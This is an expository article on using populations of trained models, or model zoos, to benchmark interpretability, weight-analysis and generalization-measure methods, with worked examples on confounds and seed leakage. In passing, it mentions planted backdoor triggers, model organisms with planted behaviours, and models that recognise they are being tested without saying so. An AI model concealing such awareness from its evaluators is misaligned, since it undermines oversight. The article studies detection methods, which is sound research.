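# Populations of Trained Models as Benchmarks for Interpretability and Model-Analysis Methods

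## Why methods that inspect a single model are hard to check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. Nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading its weights, so researchers have developed many *model-analysis methods*, which take a trained network, or *model*, and return a claim about it. Many of these methods come from interpretability, the study of how and why models produce their outputs. Others come from computer security and the theory of learning. To test such a method, researchers can train a *population* of models under one protocol, deliberately vary something, and see whether the method recovers what they varied. A population published with its weights and training records is called a *model zoo*.

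The form of the claim depends on the method. A feature-attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a patch of a photograph, by how much it contributed to the output. A similarity measure gives a number for how alike two networks are. A backdoor detector returns the probability that somebody has planted a secret trigger in a model. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious and tries to reverse-engineer the computation itself. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides its objects of study into *features*, which are human-interpretable properties of the input that a network encodes in its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), and *circuits*, which are the subsets of components and connections that carry out a given task. In one of its examples, a small language model is given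 "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" and continues with "urs". Two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, produce this continuation. The first records that "urs" followed the first "D". When "D" appears again, the second uses that record to make "urs" a more likely continuation.

The methods also differ in the access they need. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) calls a method *white-box* if it uses the model's internals (weights, activations or gradients) and *black-box* if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

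### The missing answer key

Checking a claim about a model requires knowing the right answer, and for an ordinary model nobody knows it. A direct experiment can still test some claims about behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. When explaining a script, the model said the call randomNum(10, 2) could return 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names, max and min, had misled the model. Renaming them a and b reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

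Interpretability tools matter most where no such edit exists, for instance in deciding whether a model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic has used them on such questions in the system cards (the reports published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the examples there come with caveats about how far to trust the tool.

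Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, though it is tempting to rely on it when there is no experiment. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that two popular methods, saliency maps (feature attribution drawn as a picture) and sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into a large set of candidate features), give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the explanation cannot describe anything produced by training. It may instead describe a pattern in the input data, or one that the researcher has read into the results.

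Numerical scores for explanations also have problems. They are usually meant to measure faithfulness, or how well the explanation agrees with what the model does. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists three families of test for saliency maps: randomize the model's weights and see whether the map changes, disturb the input, or retrain the model. A method may pass one and fail another. For short verbal descriptions of single neurons, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that many common metrics keep the same score after massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept occurs. Methods can't be used to check one another either, because they often contradict each other on the same model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) calls this the disagreement problem and attributes the difficulty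 of evaluation to the absence of ground truth.

Another option is to treat an expert's published analysis of a model as the correct answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out interpretability research, points out that this analysis may be subjective or incomplete, and that the AI system may have memorized it, in which case a high score would measure recall.

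Researchers keep proposing new explainability methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method and roughly 17% a new metric for evaluating one. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who named 16 different techniques for feature attribution alone. Of the respondents, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a difficulty they had faced. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who find the tools useful, since they may be more willing to respond.

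Methods are even harder to check when each paper tests them on different models. If one method succeeds on a network that reads digits and another on a language model, we can't use the two results to rank the methods, because the second problem may have been harder. Rai and colleagues criticize mechanistic interpretability on these grounds, saying that ad hoc evaluation leads to inconsistent comparisons. Training a population of models, or zoo, does not solve this problem by itself. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) observe that later work loses comparability with earlier work whenever someone makes a new zoo, which is one reason they proposed a shared dataset of models.

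### Three kinds of ground truth

*Ground truth* is the fact about a model that we use to score a method's output. In a population of models, it can be any of three things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

A *generating factor* is anything somebody sets before or during training that shapes the model. Schürholt and colleagues write the generating factors of a zoo as a triple {D, λ, A}, where D is the dataset, λ the hyperparameters, and A the architecture (the network's layout of operations). The hyperparameters include the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. A planted behaviour is also a generating factor. Researchers call a model a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, when they have deliberately trained it to have some behaviour in order to study that behaviour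 or the methods for finding it. Language models with planted behaviours are a common case.

Ground truth can also be a *measured behaviour*, meaning what the model does on a stated set of inputs, or an *internal mechanism*, meaning the computation by which the model gets from input to output. The trainer knows the generating factors from the training record, and anyone who can run the model can measure its behaviour. The mechanism is harder to establish, and it cannot be deduced from the generating factors and the behaviour.

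In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many closing as opening parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, so it rejects strings like "())(" that the first rule accepts. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. On strings where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first symbol. All the models had the same task and the same kind of data, so a description of the data would not have shown which rule a given model had learned.

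Li and colleagues then found that certain attention heads distinguished positions where nesting had broken down from positions where it had not, and that models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. To test whether the heads carry out the rule, the researchers forced all attention to spread evenly over the preceding text, which removes any such pattern. Models with one type of head, which always attends to the violations, became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Models with another type, whose target depends on how the string ends, became better. The presence of this second type therefore predicts that a model follows the nesting rule, even though the head itself works against it. A method that singled out those heads would be right if the ground truth were the model's behaviour, but not if it were the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

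Could one at least work out the mechanism when the task is simple and the training fully known? The best-studied case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic: add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks on it. The networks place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. They then give every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. An earlier study had found an algorithm, the Clock, that adds the two angles and scores c by

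cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is correct. Zhong and colleagues described a second algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, near the centre if a and b sit on opposite sides, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor gives a way to test which algorithm a network uses, because for the correct c, only the Pizza score depends on the distance between a and b. On a measure running from 0 (strong dependence on the distance) to 1 (none), a network with ordinary attention scored 0.85 and one with constant attention scored 0.17. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in hyperparameters and initial weights can lead networks trained on the same data to learn qualitatively different algorithms.

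If that is right, knowing the training data is not enough to identify the mechanism. But the finding has since been disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both Clock and Pizza networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way to recover a number from its remainders, despite their low-level differences. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues took a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had released and analysed together all the first-layer neurons that share a value of k. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed a filled disc, the shape associated with the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.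 Part of the dispute is about how much two computations can differ in detail and still count as the same algorithm. Even so, these are tiny networks with public weights and a fully known task, and specialists still disagreed about what they compute more than two years after the first paper.

### How a population tests a method

A population of trained models avoids this difficulty because the experimenter already knows what the method should find. One example is a test for *shortcuts*, features that happen to predict the right label in the training data but have little to do with the task. Biecek and colleagues describe models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but were often responding to hospital-specific artefacts, such as the presence of medical devices. To test a tool meant to reveal shortcuts, an experimenter trains some models on data that contain one and others on data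 that do not. Everything else should stay the same, or at least vary equally in both groups. The experimenter repeats each condition with several random seeds, then scores the tool on models that its designer has never seen.

Repetition over seeds matters because a single pair of models may differ by luck. But averaging over seeds, as Biderman and colleagues put it, means assuming that seed-specific details are noise and not part of what one wants to explain. That is reasonable for a shortcut in the data, but would be less so for the models of Li and colleagues, where the seed helped decide which rule a model learned. Schürholt and colleagues point out that giving every condition the same few seeds isolates the effect of the hyperparameters, but also makes some models start from identical weights, and these may develop alike at first.

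Testing a method on unseen models helps reveal whether it has merely adapted to the examples used to develop it. Near-duplicates can undermine this test. A training run yields many snapshots of the same model, and if some were used for development and others for testing, a method could score well by recognizing a model used in its development. Schürholt and colleagues therefore keep all snapshots from one run in the same split.

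A common way to score such a test is the AUROC, the chance that the tool gives a random positive model (here, one with the shortcut) a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Suppose that eight models receive these scores:

| Tool's score | Shortcut in training data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | high |
| 0.8 | no | high |
| 0.7 | yes | high |
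| 0.6 | yes | high |
| 0.5 | no | low |
| 0.4 | yes | low |
| 0.3 | no | low |
| 0.2 | no | low |

Four models with the shortcut and four without make 16 pairs. The shortcut model at 0.9 outscores all four models without the shortcut, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore three each, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The shortcut model therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75, so the tool looks useful if we ignore the last column for now.

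Among models with the same learning rate, the tool does no better than chance. At the high rate, the shortcut models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the only clean model scores 0.8, so the shortcut model scores higher in 1 of 3 pairs. At the low rate, the shortcut model scores 0.4 and the clean models score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the shortcut model scores higher in 2 of 3 pairs. The total is 3 of 6. The other 9 pairs in which the shortcut model scores higher all compare a high-rate shortcut model with a low-rate clean one. Every high-rate model outscores every low-rate model, so the tool has an AUROC of 1 as a detector of learning rates. The learning rate is a *confound*, a second difference between the groups that a method can detect instead of the one being tested. Training two models with the shortcut and two without it at each learning rate would have removed the confound.

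Eight models are also too few to rule out chance. If the scores were unrelated to the shortcut, any four of the eight would be equally likely to be the shortcut models. There are 70 ways to choose four, and 12 of them give an AUROC of 0.75 or more, so a worthless tool would do this well about one time in six. Testing a single model would have been even less informative, because a score of 0.6 means little without other models' scores to compare it with.

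Real populations have the same problem. In the parentheses experiment, no one-layer model learned the nesting rule or had the telltale attention heads, so depth alone would produce some association between the heads and the rule. Li and colleagues found that the association held within the two-layer models and within the three-layer models, and that the attention patterns improved predictions beyond what the hyperparameters gave.

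Balance and repetition make a result sound for models of the kind in the population, but it may not carry over to other models. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that read a language model's activations, all of which had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier tests. The task was to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change some naturally occurring behaviour, and none of the three improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. The researchers suggest that narrow training leaves a planted behaviour visible in the activations as something foreign to the prompt, whereas some ordinary feature of the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour.

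### The case for studying single models

Biecek and colleagues argue for studying individual models in depth, rather than looking to populations for understanding. Their precedent is neuroscience, whose founding discoveries came from single patients. Brenda Milner studied one man, known as H.M., for over fifty years, and his case revealed the hippocampus's role in forming memories. In 1986 the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza defended single-patient studies on principle, arguing that averaging over patients with different damage obscures what each could show. Similarly, if Li and colleagues had reported only the average accuracy of their 270 models on the disputed strings, that average would have hidden the models' distinct rules. Studying individual models also matters in practice, because a hospital that relies on one classifier needs to know about that classifier.

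Biecek and colleagues themselves note that neuroscience came to regard both case studies and group studies as essential, because single cases generate hypotheses and group studies test how general they are. A case study can show what is going on in one model, but measuring how often a method gets the answer right, or how widely a finding holds, requires a population of models. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call for interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Testing reproducibility already requires another model, or at least another training run.

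Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit analysis still examines one model, often at a single point in training. When researchers have looked further, the original finding has tended to hold up in modified form. A study of circuits across model sizes and stages of training found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the neurons involved could change, so a claim about a specific neuron would have held for little beyond a single network. Findings about induction heads, which continue "Mr D" with "urs" if "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, have generalized better. These heads were first discovered in a toy model, and later work found that they form in larger models just as those models get better at learning from context. It also found that a language model relies on these heads less as it memorizes a task in its weights.

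## A shared dataset of 50,360 image classifiers

Researchers can compare a new image classifier with published ones by testing it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Comparing methods for analysing classifiers requires a standard set of classifiers, and in 2022 Schürholt and colleagues pointed out that none existed, although analysis methods did share image datasets. They released 50,360 trained image classifiers, arranged in 27 zoos, as a step towards being able to "evaluate the evaluation methods".

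Their argument starts with the two options researchers had at the time. One was to reuse one of the few published zoos, most of which served a single purpose and covered a small part of the possible training settings. The other was to train a new zoo, which takes a lot of computing (the 27 zoos needed about 30,000 CPU hours) and makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones, since a lower score may only mean that the new zoo is harder.

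### Earlier collections

Two large collections appeared in February 2020. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network's accuracy can be predicted without running it on any data. They trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks (networks that slide filters across an image) on four image datasets. Each network had 4,970 weights and its own randomly chosen hyperparameters. They then trained a predictor on half of the networks and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

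For networks trained on grey versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, predictions from the full list of weights had an R² of 0.970. Predictions from a summary of only 56 numbers had an R² of 0.984, and predictions from the hyperparameters alone had 0.934. The summary consists of the mean, variance and five percentiles of each layer's filter weights, and the same statistics for its biases (the constants added to each neuron's input). The full list contains all the information in the summary, but finding percentiles requires sorting, and Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that their predictors could not learn to sort.

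The predictors also transferred to some extent. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. When predictors trained on networks for one image dataset ranked networks for another, the τ with test accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.80. On much larger networks, it was between 0.28 and 0.59. These scores are less impressive because many of the small networks had learned nothing, so part of the task was to tell failed training runs from successful ones. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10%, which is what guessing gives.

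Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, went in the opposite direction and predicted the hyperparameters from the weights. They trained 16,000 networks and saved 20 snapshots of each. The initialization method, which determines how the random starting weights are drawn, was the easiest property to predict. A short run of consecutive weights was often enough to infer a good deal about the training, and by testing different parts of the network they could find which parts reflected each choice. The optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, was detectable mostly from the biases of the convolutional layers.

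*MLDS* (2021) tested how accurately one can identify a network's training data, one of the properties Eilertsen and colleagues had already predicted. Given 1,000 networks for each of five data sources, a simple neural network identified the source of new networks with 99 to 100% accuracy. With a hundred sources, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing.

### The design of the 27 zoos

Schürholt and colleagues wanted zoos that varied more systematically. Within each zoo the image dataset and the architecture are fixed, and only the hyperparameters change. There are eight image datasets and three architectures: a small convolutional network with fewer than 3,000 weights, a medium one with 10,853, and ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with about 11 million. The two smaller architectures appear in eight pairings with an image dataset, and each pairing has three zoos:

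- The *seed-only* zoo uses one combination of hyperparameters and 1,000 different seeds.
- The *random-seed* zoo uses a grid of hyperparameter combinations and trains ten models for each, with newly drawn seeds every time.
- The *fixed-seed* zoo uses the same grid, but the ten models for each combination always have the seeds 1 to 10.

Three seed-only zoos of ResNet-18 models bring the total from 24 zoos to 27. The grid varies the initialization method, the activation function (the non-linear step applied to each neuron's output), the optimizer, the learning rate and two settings meant to limit overfitting. For MNIST, this gives 256 combinations and 2,560 models in each of the two grid zoos.

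Most models trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. The dataset includes each model's weights before training and after every epoch, its accuracy at each point, and a file listing its hyperparameters. Each zoo also has a second version with many of the weights removed, for research on making networks smaller. The dataset holds 3,844,360 sets of weights, counting every snapshot of both versions.

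A model's accuracy depends far more on its hyperparameters than on its seed. In the seed-only zoo for MNIST, the mean accuracy is 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. In the random-seed zoo, where the hyperparameters also vary, the mean is 79.9% and the standard deviation is 30.7 points, because models trained with some hyperparameter combinations hardly learn. Pairs of models in the grid zoos tend to agree on either most images or very few.

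### Predicting a model's properties from its weights

As a first benchmark, Schürholt and colleagues repeated the kind of test that the 2020 papers had introduced. They used linear predictors, which can only add up their inputs with different weightings, and gave them either a model's raw weights or a statistical summary of each layer. These are the results for the two grid zoos on MNIST:

| Property | Raw weights, random seeds | Raw weights, fixed seeds | Layer statistics, random seeds | Layer statistics, fixed seeds |
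|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization method (% correct) | 42.6 | 94.3 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Activation function (% correct) | 45.5 | 81.2 | 78.5 | 76.8 |
| Accuracy (R²) | −0.112 | 0.665 | 0.694 | 0.701 |
| Generalization gap (R²) | −0.498 | 0.054 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| Epoch (R²) | −0.955 | −0.048 | 0.143 | 0.145 |

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. Both the gap and the epoch were hard to predict in all the grid zoos.

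In the seed-only zoos, the layer statistics predicted accuracy much better, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.99, but they also predicted the epoch with an R² above 0.9. The data evidently included models at different stages of training, and accuracy rises with training. A predictor that only estimated how long a model had trained could therefore also predict accuracy well.

### How shared seeds leak the answer

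A predictor using a trained network's raw weights identified its initialization method with 94.3% accuracy when seeds were fixed, compared with 25% for guessing among the four methods. This suggests that trained weights retain clear information about how they were initialized. With random seeds, the same kind of predictor was only 42.6% accurate.

Two models with the same seed and initialization method start from identical weights. The fixed-seed zoo for MNIST uses ten seeds and four methods, so its 2,560 models have just 40 starting points, each shared by 64 models. Schürholt and colleagues put 70% of the models in the training set, so a typical test model shares its starting weights with about 45 training models. If the weights stay close enough to where they began, the predictor can identify the initialization method by matching a model to one of the 40 starting points. This matching would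 not work for a model trained with a seed outside those ten.

The layer statistics don't have this problem. They describe how widely the weights are spread, which depends on the initialization method regardless of the seed. They don't record which weight has which value, so their score hardly changes between the two zoos.

The leak can reverse a comparison between methods. Raw weights predict the initialization method better than layer statistics do in the fixed-seed zoo, by 94.3% to 79.8%, but much worse on new seeds. The same reversal occurs when predicting the accuracy of the medium networks trained on STL-10, another set of photographs. With fixed seeds, the raw weights have an R² of 0.84 and the layer statistics 0.78. With random seeds, the values are −0.80 and 0.74.

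Schürholt and colleagues expected this effect, so they published both kinds of zoo, since fixed seeds help isolate the influence of a hyperparameter. Their standard split keeps all the snapshots of a training run together, but not all the models with the same seed. A fair test of this kind on the fixed-seed zoos could train the predictor on seeds 1 to 8, for example, and test it on seeds 9 and 10.

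A related leak can occur even if every seed is new. Unterthiner and colleagues noticed it in an earlier dataset for predicting the generalization gap. That dataset had three models for each combination of hyperparameters, and the three could be divided between the training and test sets. The variance of the gap was around 10⁻⁵ among models that differed only in their seed, compared with 10⁻³ across the whole dataset, so a predictor that recognized the combination could predict the gap almost exactly. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore used each combination only once.

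The random-seed zoos have ten models per combination, and a split by training run will put models from the same combination on both sides. This may account for part of the R² of 0.694 for accuracy on MNIST. Keeping each combination on one side of the split would show how much.

### No test of an interpretability method

Schürholt and colleagues suggested that others could use the zoos to evaluate methods for interpreting or comparing models, but did not run such a test themselves. They applied a similarity measure to the models to describe how varied each zoo was, and found that a fairly small number of images was enough for a robust score.

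It isn't obvious how to run the test with these zoos. Their ground truth consists of the generating factors and some measured behaviour, mainly accuracy, so they suit methods whose output concerns those things. But a saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, and the training record doesn't contain that information. All the models in a zoo were trained on the same images, and none was given a shortcut that the others lacked. Schürholt and colleagues hoped that populations might help diagnose whether a model has learned a specific bias, but testing a method for that would require a different zoo.

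### Later zoos and their use

The closest thing to such a test came three years later, with a zoo of vision transformers (transformers that work on images). Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, trained ten base models and made 24 further-trained versions of each, for 250 models in all. They then tested MoTHeR, a method that uses the weights of a set of models to work out which ones descend from which. MoTHeR had done very well on a zoo made specially for it. Knowing which models descend from which matters for intellectual property and liability.

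Falk and colleagues tested MoTHeR on ten base models with twelve descendants each, for 120 true parent-child links. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the real links and reports few false ones. When the descendants were successive snapshots of one training run, MoTHeR reached an F1 of 0.82, which corresponds to 98 of the 120 links. When the descendants differed in seed, the score fell to 0.09, or 11 links. It was about 0.08 when they differed in learning rate or in the design of the final layer, and zero when they differed in optimizer.

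The method's accuracy never fell below 98.5%, but this means little. There are nearly 17,000 possible links among 130 models, and a method that reported none would be right about more than 99% of them.

This result is good evidence for the comparability argument. A method that looked excellent on its developers' own models failed on someone else's, and others can now try to do better on the same set. The test was modest, though, because it covered only one method and was run by the people who made the zoo.

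*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent et al., 2025) questions whether varying the hyperparameters produces models that differ in interesting ways. It draws on statistical physics, where a substance changes gradually within a phase and abruptly between phases. Earlier work had found similar behavior in neural networks as the noisiness of training and the amount of data relative to model size vary. The paper's twelve new zoos cover all the known phases with about 2,500 models, including 264 small language models. Each model comes with measurements of how its error changes as its weights change, so analysis methods can be tested on predicting more than accuracy.

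So far, the shared dataset mostly hasn't solved the problem it was meant to solve. In the same 2025 paper, Schürholt and colleagues write that most studies that infer a model's properties from its weights still train their own zoos, which limits comparison. Some of them made the same complaint in 2022. *WeightCLIP* (2026), which tries to match models with the datasets they learned from, used 10,000 convolutional networks and 1,000 ResNet-18 models trained for the purpose.

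None of these later papers uses the 2022 zoos to test an interpretability method. Zoos have mainly been used as training data. In *Hyper-Representations* (2024), a dissertation that includes the original zoo paper as a chapter, Schürholt trains networks to compress the weights of other networks, then uses the compressed form to predict their properties or to generate new ones. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) likewise lists model zoos as the data source for methods that generate weights. Eilertsen's group came nearer to interpretability with *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (2024), which maps 13,000 trained networks so that an analyst can pick out clusters and see what their members have in common. However, the map is meant for exploration, and the group has its own collection of networks.

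*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) argues against purpose-built zoos because they are expensive to train and so large that they are difficult to share. It proposes training instead on models that people have uploaded to Hugging Face, a public repository, and reports results as good as those from zoos and often better. Public models may be a sensible source of training data, but they are less useful for testing analysis methods. Their documentation often lacks details of how they were trained, which leaves no known answers to check a method's results against.

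There are also good reasons to make new zoos. A network with 3,000 weights is a poor stand-in for the models people now want to understand, and no fixed dataset can suit every question. In November 2026, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis built four new zoos for *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, with models of up to 86 million weights. They said the existing zoos with the architectures they needed varied only the seed and were not fully public. The ResNet-18 zoos from 2022 did vary only the seed, but Falk and colleagues varied several hyperparameters in their vision transformers.

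Starting afresh seems to have hurt the results for SANE, a method from Schürholt's dissertation that they compared with their own. In predicting the accuracy of ResNet-18 models, SANE reached a τ of only 0.63, while their own method reached 0.90 and even simple layer statistics reached 0.84. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to their training set, which was about five times smaller than the one used in SANE's original evaluation. They may well be right, but the new zoo also varies the learning rate and weight decay, which could also have lowered SANE's score.

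## Testing measures that predict generalization

The predictors in the last section learned to estimate a network's accuracy from the weights of thousands of other networks. Learning theorists look for a more general method, a fixed formula that takes one trained network and its training data and returns a number indicating how well the network will do on new data. They call such a formula a *generalization measure*, or complexity measure. It cannot use test images, but it should track the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

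Networks often have more weights than training images and still do well on new images. A formula that reliably tracked the gap between performance on training images and on new ones would help explain why, and would let engineers compare models without setting data aside. Predicting this gap suits a benchmark because the ground truth is measured behaviour, and the only uncertainty comes from the limited number of test images.

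### Forty measures on one population

By 2019, theorists had proposed dozens of generalization measures but had usually tested each on only a few models, often on toy problems. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on the same networks. They chose three values for each of seven factors: depth, width, learning rate, optimizer, batch size (the number of images per training step), dropout (the share of neurons randomly switched off during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeated runs, and another set trained on photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

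Training stopped when each network reached the same training loss, rather than after a fixed number of epochs. Otherwise some networks would have fitted their training images more closely than others, and the loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. The tiny differences in loss that remained still had a rank correlation of 0.149 with the gap.

The simplest measures count a network's weights. Others depend on how large the weights are. For example, the *spectral norm* of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Theorists had proved upper bounds on the generalization gap, and these bounds grow with the product of the spectral norms over all layers. *Path norm* combines the weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures reflect how small a change to the weights can cause the network to make mistakes on its training images.

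Jiang and colleagues first used Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure and the generalization gap rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. This can mislead because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this population. A measure that ranked networks by depth alone, ordering equally deep ones at random, would reach a τ of 0.362, about the same as path norm.

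They therefore also took one factor at a time. For depth, this means sorting the networks into 729 groups of three that differ only in depth, computing τ within each group, and averaging the results to get a score called ψ. The mean of the seven ψ scores is Ψ. The measure that reads off depth has a Ψ of only 0.11, because it can succeed on just one factor in seven. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

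| Measure | ψ, learning rate | ψ, dropout | ψ, depth | ψ, width | τ, all pairs | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | −0.909 | −0.171 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.722 | −0.724 | −0.909 | −0.218 | −0.559 | −0.482 |
| Same product, rescaled for depth | −0.722 | −0.724 | 0.909 | −0.218 | 0.102 | −0.223 |
| Path norm | 0.216 | −0.190 | 0.925 | 0.178 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
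| Sharpness, relative to size of weights | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.742 | 0.316 | 0.726 | 0.498 |

The two spectral measures show how much depth can matter. They rank equally deep networks identically, so their results differ only in the depth column, where −0.909 becomes 0.909. That change raises τ from −0.559 to 0.102.

The product of spectral norms did worse than guessing on all seven factors. Networks with a larger product tended to have smaller gaps, the reverse of what the bounds suggest. The best measure was a form of sharpness measured by disturbing each weight in proportion to its size. Its Ψ was slightly higher than that of the last row, which is the true gap with random noise of about two percentage points added. But its τ was much lower, so it ranked the whole population much less well than the noisy gap did.

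### Conditioning on the generating factors

Varying one factor at a time does not remove every confound. Changing only the learning rate, for example, may alter both the measure and the gap even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test of whether a measure still carries information about the gap once some of the factors are known. A 2020 competition used this test as its scoring rule, in the following form.

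Take two models, a and b. Let M be +1 if the measure is higher for a and −1 if it is higher for b, and let G be the same for the gap. Choose a set S of factors, such as depth and learning rate, and sort the models into groups that share the same values of those factors. With two depths and two learning rates, there are four groups. Within each group k, count how often each combination of M and G occurs among the pairs. The *conditional mutual information* between them is

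I(M; G | S) = Σₖ pₖ Σ p(m, g | k) · log [ p(m, g | k) / ( p(m | k) · p(g | k) ) ]

where pₖ is the weight of each group (all groups count equally) and the inner sum runs over the four combinations of m and g. The score is

score = minimum over S of I(M; G | S) / H(G | S)

where H(G | S) is the entropy of G, or how uncertain its value is when only the factors in S are known. Dividing by it puts the score between 0 and 1.

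If S contains depth, all the models in a group are equally deep, so the measure that reads off depth gives them all the same value. M and G are then independent, so p(m, g | k) equals p(m | k) · p(g | k). The fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the whole sum is 0. Because the score is the minimum over all choices of S, the measure scores zero however well it predicts the gap across different depths.

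In the 2019 results, the product of spectral norms scored 0.239 with no factors known, 0.104 with depth known, and 0.042 with the least favourable pair of factors known. The score for the number of weights fell to zero once depth and width were both known, because those two factors determine it.

On a scale of 0 to 100, a measure that orders 75% of pairs correctly in every group scores about 19, and one that orders 60% correctly scores about 3. But a measure that orders only 25% correctly also scores about 19, because mutual information does not depend on the direction of a relationship. In the 2019 study, a variant of the spectral measure ranked the networks backwards but still had the highest score of any real measure, 0.056 against 0.054 for the best sharpness measure.

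### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) let researchers test an idea without training thousands of networks themselves, which few could afford. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned a number, and the organisers ran the code on their own server.

The models came in eight sets, called tasks and numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2, which together had 150 models. Tasks 4 and 5 were hidden and used for a public leaderboard, and each team could submit to it up to five times a day. Only Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner, and each team had one attempt at them. The tasks differed in their images, architectures and varied factors, so a measure tuned to one set might fail on another.

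The winners were Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma of the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe a measure that multiplies two numbers. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, reflects how well the network separates the classes in its activations. For two classes i and j it uses the ratio

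(spread of class i + spread of class j) / distance between their centres

which is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the other. For the second number, they blended pairs of training images from the same class in equal parts and recorded how often the network misclassified the blend. They expected a network with tight clusters and few such errors to have a small gap. The table compares this measure with another of theirs, which uses the network's margins (roughly, how far an input is from the boundary between two classes) on blended images.

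| Task | Images | Winning measure | Margin on blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (public) | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 (public) | House numbers | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4 (leaderboard) | CINIC-10 | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| 5 (leaderboard) | CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| 6 (final) | Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| 7 (final) | Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| 8 (final) | Clothing | 9.24 | 1.48 |
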